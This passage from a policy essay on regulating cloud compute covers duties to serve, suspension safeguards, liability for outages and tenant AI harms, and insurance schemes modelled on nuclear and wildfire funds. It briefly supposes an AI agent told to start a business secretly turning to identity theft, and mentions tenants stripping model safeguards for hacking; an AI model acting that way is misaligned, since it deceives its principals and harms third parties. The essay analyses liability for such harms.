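Finally, the rules could require a provider to give notice before it withdraws a service. Moving to another cloud can take weeks or months, so a hospital's software supplier, for example, needs warning if the provider discontinues a product or ends the contract. This duty conflicts with a power to cut customers off at once.

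### Serving everyone and refusing some

Amazon's suspension of Parler in January 2021 showed the danger of letting private companies decide when to cut off customers. On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, that it would suspend its account the following night. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler could not reliably remove such material. Parler sued, arguing that its contract required 30 days' notice, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned with another host in mid-February.

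Amazon had a serious reason to cut off Parler and may well have been right. But it wrote the rule, decided that Parler had broken it and imposed the penalty, all without independent review beforehand. Another owner could use the same power against a newspaper or a trade union.

Ramzanali would require providers to disclose their policies on denying service. Parler would have known Amazon's rules in advance, but Amazon would still have decided whether Parler had broken them. The proposal includes both a neutrality rule and know-your-customer requirements, so it needs a way to decide which prevails when they conflict.

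A statute could impose a general duty to serve, with a short list of exceptions. A provider would have to accept any customer that pays and passes the required checks. It could refuse or suspend a customer only for non-payment, a failed identity check, a legal ban such as an export control, an order from a court or regulator, or evidence that the account was attacking other people's systems. It would have to give written reasons, and an independent tribunal would hear appeals within, say, three days. In an emergency, the provider or regulator could suspend a customer immediately, but the suspension would lapse after 72 hours unless the tribunal extended it.

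This works well for an attack in progress. If an account is breaking into outside systems and a victim complains, the provider can immediately block the account's outgoing connections. If the activity turns out to be an authorised security test, the tenant can show proof of permission and be reconnected the same day.

It also works acceptably for the developer accused of lying about its owners. A mistaken 72-hour suspension would waste $7.2 million of rented chip time, but developers regularly save a model's state during training, so they could resume without losing much work. The law would need to specify who pays for the mistake.

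Parler is a harder test, because nothing on the list covers violent posts by a tenant's users. Amazon would have had to keep hosting Parler until a court or regulator ordered otherwise, even if it believed that another attack was being organised there. The legislature could add incitement to imminent violence to the list. Amazon could then have suspended Parler for 72 hours, but the tribunal, rather than Amazon, would have read the posts and decided whether the suspension should continue. The disadvantage is that a public body would be ruling on speech, and some people would trust it even less than Amazon.

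Suspending a customer's account can itself put the public at risk. Suppose criminals hijack the account of a company that hosts hospital records. Closing the account would stop the attack, but hospitals would lose access to their records. The statute should require the narrowest measure that works, such as isolating the hijacked machines, and allow a full shutdown only if leaving the service on would do more harm than shutting it down.

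Giving a tenant written reasons can alert a criminal, so the tribunal may have to see the full evidence while the tenant gets only a summary until the investigation is over. The law also needs to penalise providers for refusing harmless customers, because if it punishes them only for serving dangerous ones, they will turn away anyone who looks doubtful.

### Trade secrets, privacy and political pressure

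Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could expose trade secrets such as training techniques. The worry is greater when the provider competes with the tenant, as Google does with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would limit most checks to billing and hardware data, and suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Hardware data can still reveal something about a tenant's methods, so the law should also bar a provider's compliance staff from sharing it with colleagues who build models. Confidential computing would protect secrets better, but it would stop the provider from examining a suspicious job unless the tenant cooperated.

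The privacy objection is strongest against broad schemes like the 2024 proposal. A high threshold would limit the detailed checks to a few companies, but they would still have to hand over their directors' and owners' home addresses and dates of birth. Sending these details abroad is also a problem, and the European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government. That would require an agreement with each ally, and a government that wanted to protect a national champion might share very little.

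Political abuse is the hardest of these objections to answer. Curl and Rozenshtein fear that officials could cut off companies the governing party dislikes, or threaten to do so to gain leverage on unrelated matters. Heim and colleagues call for an appeals process. A time limit would strengthen it, because officials would have to justify each extension to a tribunal they do not control. Publishing the number of orders, and how many the tribunal overturned, would make a pattern of abuse easier to spot. But these safeguards work only when there is a formal order, and an official could instead phone a provider and suggest that it drop a customer. A duty to serve would give some protection, because the provider could reply that the law does not allow it to refuse, and the customer could sue if the provider gave in.

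## Who is liable when compute fails or is used to cause harm

Safety duties will not prevent every outage or attack, so the law also has to settle who pays the victims. Providers have much more control over outages, which involve their own systems, than over attacks by their customers, which can happen even when the machines work as they should. Yet courts have often shielded public utilities from claims over outages.

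### What a cloud contract pays after an outage

A business that loses service looks first to its contract. Providers usually promise that a service will be available for a stated share of each month and give *service credits*, or discounts on the bill, when they miss the target. Suppose an online shop pays $40,000 a month and gets 30 per cent back if availability falls below 99 per cent. A 15-hour outage in a 30-day month cuts availability to 97.9 per cent, so the shop receives $12,000, even if it lost $300,000 in profit.

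The credit is often the only remedy. If the customer can claim more, a liability cap typically limits the total to what it paid over the previous year, here $480,000, and another clause usually excludes lost profits. A large bank may negotiate better terms, but a small shop has to take what the provider offers. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers by their spending, points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago; disclaimers for software mostly still hold.

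A person who rings a helpline that runs on the failed cloud has no such contract and would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs that doesn't depend on a contract. Tort law mainly covers careless injury to people and damage to their property, and offers much less protection against purely financial losses. A caller who missed a payment deadline would probably get nothing. One who could not reach an ambulance would have a more plausible claim, unless the courts limited the cloud provider's liability as they have limited that of electricity companies.

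### The New York blackout cases

On 13 July 1977 a power failure left most of New York City dark for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, aged 77, lived in a block of flats in Queens where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day he went down to the basement to fetch some, fell on the unlit and defective stairs, and sued both the landlord and Consolidated Edison, the electricity company. Strauss was a Con Edison customer for his flat, but the contract for electricity on the stairs was with the landlord.

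A jury in an earlier case had found Con Edison grossly negligent. An employee had failed to follow instructions to cut demand after lightning hit the system. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), New York's highest court nevertheless held that the company owed Strauss no duty of care on those stairs. The judges reasoned that if a tenant could sue, so could guests, delivery workers, shoppers and people in offices, and that the court had a responsibility to place "controllable limits on liability". They relied on older cases, including one where a warehouse burned down after a water company allegedly supplied too little pressure to the hydrants. The ruling did not affect Strauss's claim against the landlord.

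Judge Meyer dissented, arguing that the majority had assumed without evidence that paying the victims would crush Con Edison. The company could ask its regulator for higher rates or a lower return to shareholders, which would spread the cost over millions of people instead of leaving it with the injured. Meyer thought it perverse that a company should owe less the more people it hurt, and would have made Con Edison prove that it needed protection from liability.

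New York courts have continued to apply the rule. The Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court, did so in *Armstrong v City of New York, Inc* (2005), a case about the blackout of August 2003. Sewage works lost power and spilled waste, which drifted into two bays in New Jersey, and the authorities closed the shellfish beds for more than two weeks. The clammers sued Con Edison and lost because they were not its customers. In another case, summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, a person who fell during a power cut was a shareholder in the cooperative that owned the building, but the court held that this connection to the utility was still not close enough for liability.

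Con Edison's customers can recover losses from a service interruption only if they prove gross negligence, because the company's rate schedule, which its regulator approved, excludes liability for ordinary negligence. They still have a little more protection than non-customers, who cannot recover even with that proof.

### Should designation keep that protection?

These are New York cases, and courts elsewhere need not follow them, but their reasoning would favor a cloud provider. AWS has an enormous number of indirect users, and the chain from electricity to sewage to clams resembles one from a database to records software to a hospital. A court could reach the same result even if compute were not designated a utility. But designation would give the provider's lawyers an established line of precedent to cite, and a regulator that approved the provider's standard terms might lend official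 weight to the liability limits in them. A designation statute should therefore address liability explicitly.

One argument for keeping the protection is that an electricity company must supply every applicant, including those whose losses in a blackout would be huge. The judges in *Strauss* noted that obligation, and a cloud provider with a duty to serve would be in a similar position. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes deciding whether a business should bear losses regardless of fault by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. By that test, the case for making cloud providers bear the losses from outages is mixed. The provider can do more than anyone to reduce the risk, but one defect can hurt thousands of customers on the same day, which makes the loss hard to insure.

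But Meyer's objection is stronger for compute than it was for electricity. A provider that sets its own prices doesn't need a regulator's permission to spread the cost of liability. It can raise its prices if its large competitors face the same liability.

How a provider should be held liable can also depend on the type of loss. Suppose an outage takes down an emergency line, leaving 20 people with injuries worth $1 million each, and five million other people each lose $40 worth of time. The injuries total $20 million and the lost time totals $200 million. A court and a company of Amazon's size could handle 20 injury claims. But five million claims for $40 would cost more to prove than they would pay. A fine would make the provider bear that loss without five million hearings.

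The statute should probably let people sue a compute provider for death or injury caused by its gross negligence or breach of a reliability duty, whether or not they were its customers. It could leave small financial losses to the regulator and business losses to contract. A hospital or software company that dealt directly with the victim would still be liable for its own negligence, such as failing to arrange a backup.

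### When a tenant's AI does the harm

Different rules could determine when a company has to pay for harm done by a tenant, how much a victim can collect from any one party, and who can be sued. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it was careless, while under *strict liability* it pays even if it was careful. *Joint and several liability* lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the responsible parties. *Channelling* sends every claim to a single party, as nuclear law does with the operator of a plant.

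Suppose a tenant uses an AI model on rented machines to break into a payment network and causes $500 million in losses. A court holds the model's developer 70 per cent responsible, the compute operator 20 per cent and the tenant 10 per cent.

| Rule | When the operator pays | The most a victim can collect from it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each pays its own share | If it failed to take reasonable care | $100 million |
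| Strict liability, each pays its own share | Even if it took every precaution | $100 million |
| Joint and several liability, added to either of these | If it is one of the liable parties | $500 million, though it can then claim the others' shares from them |
| Channelling to the developer | Never | Nothing |
| Channelling to the operator | Always | $500 million |

Negligence law already applies to compute operators. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty of care to people whom their activities foreseeably endanger, with or without a contract. The paper covers developers and leaves cloud providers for later work, but much of its reasoning applies to them too. A company that enables somebody else's crime is generally not liable if the crime was unforeseeable. If it was foreseeable, US states differ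 on whether the company is liable, as they have over gun manufacturers and mass shootings. An operator that ignored a victim's complaint about an attack in progress would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but one that had passed every check and received no complaint would have a good defence.

Strict liability applies to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and judges are reluctant to add to it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects they won't add AI if they see it as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. In the same article, Anat Lior of Drexel University says frontier labs should bear the primary responsibility, but companies hosting a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

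### Porcaro's proposal to make the host pay

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes classifying advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote in July, as details of OpenAI's break-ins were still emerging. Under the proposal, a model's hosting provider and its user might be jointly and severally liable for any harm that results from testing or using it.

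The argument for strict liability starts from developers' own statements that their models are getting better at hacking and that no guardrail is reliable. If they are right, some danger remains however careful everyone is, as with dynamite. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from interpreting current research to decide what reasonable care required, and it would stop AI companies from leaving the public to bear their costs.

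Porcaro concedes that this is not a "slam-dunk", since the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm rather than stolen data or lost money. The term "hosting provider" is also ambiguous. It could mean the company that runs a model and sells access to it, or the company that owns the machines the model runs on. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the user and so would be liable under either definition. Whether the company that rented it the machines would also be liable depends on the definition, and that company may have seen nothing unusual.

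The traditional tests for an abnormally dangerous activity also don't fit the owner of the machines well. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and whether it is common. Renting out computers is common and valuable, and nearly all of it is harmless. It would be easier to defend a narrower version of the proposal that covered only hosting tests of an AI model's hacking ability with its safeguards removed.

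### The Future of Life Institute's bills

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, published a model bill for state legislatures that takes the opposite approach to liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm. If one company trained the original model and another enhanced it, they would be jointly and severally liable.

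The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness for at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. The $500 million attack on a payment network would qualify only if it significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A frontier developer is one that has conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and also develops, maintains or controls a model capable of such harm. Passive investors do not count, so Amazon's stake in Anthropic would not by itself make Amazon liable.

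The bill exempts companies that merely supply compute, cloud hosting, networks or storage. A company loses the exemption if it directs or "materially shape[s]" the design, training or release of the model, or if it and the developer are under common management. Google would be liable for Gemini even though it also supplies the data centres. It is less clear whether a provider would lose the exemption if its engineers helped a customer speed up a training run, because the bill does not define material shaping.

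Developers would have few defences. They could not plead that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by that model or its derivatives. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, justifies this partly on the grounds that fault is hard to prove when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

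This works much like channelling, but the exemption covers only the new strict liability, so a victim could still sue a cloud provider for negligence.

A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), is stricter on hosts. It defines "distributor" to include anyone who makes a frontier model available to third parties by hosting it. Distributors would be jointly and severally liable with the developer if the model was defective and their own conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider, among other things, whether the companies involved had monitored its use and controlled access to it. A cloud provider that sells access to Claude from its catalogue would plainly be a distributor. One that rents bare machines to a developer probably would not, though "hosting" could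 arguably cover that too.

Congress has also focused on developers and users. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A Senate draft would create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it could preempt bills like the Institute's.

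### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A standard principle of tort law places liability on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein call it a useful starting point but warn that people will disagree about who that party is. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, for example, the developer, the company that deployed the chatbot, the platform that spread the advice and the user could each have done something to prevent the harm.

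Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, an average of $5 million a year. The developer can add a safeguard, and the operator can screen its tenants.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in the chance of harm | Average harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguard | $1 million | 0.6 points | $3 million | $2 million |
| Operator's screening | $2 million | 0.3 points | $1.5 million | –$0.5 million |

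Only the safeguard is worth its cost. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would spend $1 million on the safeguard to save $3 million, and the operator would rightly do nothing. This is the situation the Institute's first bill fits best.

Now suppose that an anonymous tenant downloads a model and strips out its safeguards. The developer can no longer prevent misuse, but the operator can still check who is renting its machines. Screening is worth its $2 million cost if it cuts the chance of harm by 0.6 percentage points, which avoids $3 million in expected harm. A rule that made only the developer liable would leave the operator with no financial reason to screen.

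Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on the size of the possible harm. Screening that costs $2 million and cuts the chance of an attack by 0.3 percentage points is worth the cost if the harm would exceed about $667 million. For the worst attacks, it may be worth having both precautions if screening catches cases the safeguard would miss.

The operator will screen the anonymous tenant only if it expects to bear enough of the loss. If a strict liability rule made it pay 20 per cent, screening would save it $600,000 a year and cost $2 million, so it would not screen. Joint and several liability solves this because the operator would owe the whole $500 million and could not recover any of it from a tenant it can't identify.

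Negligence combined with joint and several liability gives the right incentive in both situations. Under a test from the American judge Learned Hand, an operator is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would prevent on average. The operator would not be negligent for skipping screening in the original example, but it would be for skipping it with the anonymous tenant. Strict liability would also lead the operator to screen the anonymous tenant, but the operator would still pay an average of $2 million a year for harm that screening cannot prevent. The weakness of negligence is that a court has to estimate these figures, and nobody knows them precisely.

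A legislature could also make the operator liable only when other parties are not liable or cannot pay. For example, an AI agent told to start a business might secretly turn to identity theft. Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, the developer would pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen this (Weil 2025, *The Case for AI Liability*). The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let a company that deploys a model seek dismissal of a claim if the developer is "available and solvent", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

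A similar rule for compute would let victims sue a careless operator when they cannot reach the developer or the tenant. It would matter most for downloaded models developed abroad, since a judgment against a foreign laboratory may be impossible to enforce. However, it could lead operators to prefer rich, established tenants, because victims could sue those tenants instead.

### How operators would respond

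Operators cannot see inside most of their tenants' jobs, so strict liability would often hold them responsible for harm they had no means of detecting. That is a good reason to prefer a negligence rule, which would judge them by what they could have known from the tenant's identity, its bills, outside complaints and any order from the regulator. But a negligence rule can reward operators for not finding out. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers might avoid investigating risks because the records could later help a plaintiff, and operators could avoid knowledge of misuse by keeping no logs. The Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep safety records for six years and let a court count missing records against them. A compute law could apply the same rule to the records operators must keep.

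Liability could also make operators refuse lawful customers. Suppose a small security firm would bring an operator $50,000 a year in profit, but each year there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that somebody hijacks the firm's tools and causes $500 million of harm. The average loss is $100,000 a year. If the operator were strictly liable for the full amount, it would turn the firm away, even if the firm's work prevented far more harm than it risked. If it were liable only for negligence, it could carry out the required checks and accept the firm as a customer.

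Strict liability fits especially badly with a duty to serve, because the operator would be paying for harm caused by customers it was not allowed to refuse. It could charge riskier customers more, but a neutrality rule might forbid that unless the law accepted risk as a reason for different prices. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that strict liability can also leave potential victims worse off if it raises the cost of insuring themselves by more than the extra safety is worth.

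Contracts can change who ultimately pays. A provider can require a tenant to indemnify it, which means repaying whatever the provider has to pay victims. If the tenant is a large developer, the indemnity may do no harm, since it moves the cost to the company best able to prevent the attack. An indemnity from an anonymous tenant is worthless, so the provider still has a reason to screen. Indemnities become a problem when a powerful company uses them to push the cost onto a weak one that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends joint and several liability for AI harms and wants Congress to consider limiting such use of indemnities by powerful developers.

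Both of the Institute's bills would void contracts that make other companies indemnify a frontier developer. A cloud provider could still demand an indemnity from the developer. That works in the safeguard example, but much less well when a startup has to cover harm caused by the provider's own carelessness. A compute law should let providers pass on the cost of a tenant's misconduct but not the cost of their own.

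### Should compliance be a defence?

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, by default, compliance with regulation is evidence of reasonable care but not a safe harbour. An operator that had checked its tenant, kept its records and obeyed every order could cite this in its defence, but could still be held liable. Under the Institute's product liability bill, too, following the rules does not by itself defeat a claim.

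An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for very large harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that published the reports could still be protected if it was careless but not reckless. Ball suggests a safe harbour for companies that meet the industry's best practices. A company could still use a different method if it thought it was better, but it could then be sued as usual.

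A full defence makes costs predictable and gives companies a strong reason to comply. But they gain little by doing more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that this could freeze safety practice while the field is still learning what works.

A compute provider's liability should depend on whether it chose to serve the customer. If a provider suspends a customer, the tribunal orders it to restore the account, and the customer then launches an attack, the provider should have a complete defence because it was legally required to restore access. It should have the same defence if it had to accept a customer that passed the required identity checks, as long as it had no later warning.

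For reliability failures, however, compliance should count only as evidence of care, because the provider knows its systems far better than a regulator will. The faulty automation behind the AWS outage of October 2025 could have passed any inspection that checked only for enough backup copies. If compliance were a complete defence, AWS would have had less reason to look for the defect in its own systems.

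### The case for a smaller role for tort law

Ball would give the courts a much smaller role. Ball observes that many innovations, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers, developed with limited exposure to lawsuits. Software has had similar protection by custom rather than by statute, and judges could end it at any time without legislation. Ball also doubts that judges and juries can handle technical questions, and writes in a reply to readers on Hyperdimensional that liability should not be used to radically change how companies behave. Fathom, an AI policy organisation where Ball is a fellow, adds that a jury may have to decide whether a precaution was reasonable ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed beyond recognition.

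Ball proposes contracts instead, with AI systems acting for each side negotiating terms to suit the risk. A florist might get a generous indemnity and a hospital a more limited one. Lawmakers could set minimum standards, and participating companies would be shielded from tort claims. Ball notes that cloud providers already indemnify customers for low-risk uses. Ball excludes catastrophes from the scheme and thinks liability does little to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

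A reader's comment beneath the essay replies that the hardest question in this debate is what a careless developer owes to an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Leaving the loss with the stranger is also a policy choice, and an odd one, since the developer could have spent more on safety and the stranger could not. Weil makes the related point that a bystander, unlike a dissatisfied user, can't put market pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor.

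Ball partly allows for this, since the contracts could include compensation for third parties. But the companies would decide how much to compensate people who had no say in the contract. That might be tolerable if the law set a decent minimum and let victims enforce it directly, though the system would then look much like tort law with preset damages.

The doubts about juries are more serious, and people who are friendlier to lawsuits share them. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who wrote the developer-spending proposal with Ball, considers negligence the best tort rule for general-purpose models because it takes account of their benefits to society. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also calls tort liability inadequate on its own and in some respects "actively perverse", and wants government or neutral experts to examine the risks beforehand. Detailed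 safety duties would help with both problems. A jury deciding whether an operator took reasonable care could start from a published list of checks instead of inventing one after the event.

Ball's preference for contract seems right for dealings between a provider and its business customers. An online shop can buy a backup, pay for better terms or insure its profits, but a person waiting for an ambulance can't.

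## Paying for losses larger than a company can bear

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant and its insurers can pay. Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. This leaves victims without full compensation and gives the company less reason to be careful.

### Why the threat of damages runs out

Suppose a compute operator could raise $10 billion before going bankrupt and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $60 billion loss. The harm averages $60 million a year, but the company would never pay more than $10 billion, so its own average cost is $10 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would prevent an average of $30 million of harm a year but save the company only $5 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

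Liability gives a company even less incentive to adopt measures that make an accident smaller. A backup system that cut the loss from $60 billion to $20 billion would save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. Weil concludes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that direct liability is a poor way to regulate uninsurable risks.

Disasters outside AI have caused losses on this scale. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Amazon or Google could probably pay $60 billion over several years, but a specialist cloud company like CoreWeave could not. A high share price doesn't ensure that a company could compensate victims, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected future business, which a catastrophe might destroy.

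A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof by putting each data centre into a separate subsidiary with large debts and few other assets. Victims may then be unable to reach the parent's money. A compute statute would need to make the parent liable for harm caused by its subsidiaries.

### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Insurance could in theory restore the missing incentive, if an insurer were willing to cover the whole $60 billion. The insurer would have to charge at least $60 million a year, and could take $30 million off the premium if the company installed the safeguard. The company would then have a reason to spend $20 million on it.

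Munich Re and several startups sell standalone AI liability cover with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Covering a $60 billion loss would take 1,200 of the largest policies. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI has also struggled to buy enough cover, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, Josephine Wolff writes in Tufts Now.

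Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, says insurers are cautious because they lack reliable data on AI losses and fear that the losses could be enormous. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few claims so far and that the industry still needed to understand how the risks add up (Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A car insurer knows that its customers will not all crash on the same day, but an insurer whose customers all use the same cloud or the same model could face claims from all of them at once.

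Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written three exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*).

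Other policies may still pay. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber or property insurance could cover lost business when an AI logistics platform fails. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. For a compute operator, coverage depends heavily on the cause of the loss. The AWS outage of October 2025 began in ordinary database software, so a generative AI exclusion should not apply to a similar failure. The exclusion would be much more likely to apply to an attack by a tenant's model.

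Data centre owners are also turning to captive insurers, which are owned by the businesses they insure, to cover physical risks (Naik, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*). A captive can organise a company's savings, but it adds nothing to the corporate group's total resources unless it buys cover from outside insurers.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

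Nuclear power companies faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability and provides a way to pay victims up to that limit. The plant's owner bears all the liability and must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

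| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Levy after the accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent on the levy | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

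The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. Private insurance for a site with one reactor costs its owner an average of $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners pay nothing toward the second layer until an accident uses up the first. They then pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full levy would take more than six years. Spreading out the payments protects the owners' finances, but some victims might have to wait.

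For losses above the cap, the act sets out a procedure for Congress to consider more compensation. It does not specify a funding source, so victims have no guarantee of full payment.

The scheme has worked well so far, but it has been tested little. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has reached the second layer. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the scheme's limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because the industry would pay the levy once for each damaged reactor.

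Abolishing the cap would not by itself make more money available to pay for losses. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators’ Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists each country's rules. France caps an operator's liability at €700 million. Germany has no cap but requires operators to have €2.5 billion available. Japan also has no cap but requires only ¥120 billion for a large reactor, less than $1 billion at recent exchange rates. After Fukushima, the Japanese government had to provide financial support.

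A compute version of the nuclear levy would have far fewer contributors. If the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute each paid $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear levy's total, each would have to pay $3 billion, which would be a significant expense but one they could afford.

The levy also does little to punish carelessness, because the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else. Nuclear owners have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of losing an expensive plant or having a regulator shut it down. But a compute operator might lose no equipment when a tenant uses its machines for an attack.

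### California's wildfire fund

Electricity companies in California are a closer comparison, since their everyday operations can start fires that destroy whole towns. New York's courts have largely protected Con Edison from claims by people who were not its customers, but California's courts make an electricity company pay for property that its equipment burns, even if the company was careful.

In November 2018 a power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later, facing possible wildfire liabilities of more than $30 billion. Millions of people needed its electricity, so the company could not be liquidated. It kept operating while victims negotiated with lenders, insurers and shareholders over what it could pay.

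The eventual settlement gave a trust for fire victims $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. Victims' compensation therefore depended partly on the share price of the company responsible for the fires, and the trust has paid about 70 per cent of what it judged their claims to be worth. Victims of a bankrupt cloud provider could end up in the same position, because hospitals and banks would need the provider to keep running.

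California created its wildfire fund under AB 1054 in July 2019 to prevent another such bankruptcy. The fund was to have about $21 billion, half from a charge on customers' bills and half from the shareholders of three companies. PG&E pays 64.2 per cent of the shareholders' half, Southern California Edison 31.5 per cent and San Diego Gas & Electric 4.3 per cent. Much of the money is collected before it is needed, unlike the nuclear levy.

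The company that started a fire covers roughly the first $1 billion of claims in a year, normally through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. The state's utility regulator then decides whether the company acted prudently. If the company did not, it must repay the fund, but only up to 20 per cent of its shareholders' investment in power lines and related equipment, measured over three years.

To keep that cap, a company needs a *safety certificate*, which requires an approved fire-prevention plan, a safety committee on its board and executive pay that depends partly on safety. A certified company is also presumed to have acted prudently unless its critics raise serious doubt, in which case it must prove that it did. It loses the cap if it consciously disregarded safety.

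The Eaton Fire of January 2025 severely strained this arrangement. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles. Edison, whose equipment is suspected of starting the fire, had received its latest safety certificate the month before. State officials estimated insured losses alone at up to about $15 billion, and the fund's administrator warned that the fire could exhaust the fund. If the fund paid $15 billion and the regulator found Edison imprudent, Edison would have to repay only about $4 billion. Most of the remaining cost would fall on the other contributors, including PG&E's customers hundreds of miles away.

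In September 2025 California passed another law, SB 254, which provides up to $18 billion more for later fires, with the cost again split between customers and shareholders. This keeps the system going, but one fire may have used up money that was meant to last well over a decade.

A certificate for compute operators should therefore carry fewer benefits than the one California gives utilities. It could reasonably lower an operator's contribution to a shared fund. A cap on what the operator owes for its own carelessness is much harder to defend, because an inspector can approve a good plan without knowing whether the company will carry it out.

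A compute fund would also take time to build. With the world's cloud revenue at $168 billion a quarter, a 1 per cent levy would raise about $6.7 billion a year, and the fund would take seven and a half years to reach $50 billion. No single government could tax all of that revenue, so a national fund would grow more slowly.

### Making the rest of the industry pay

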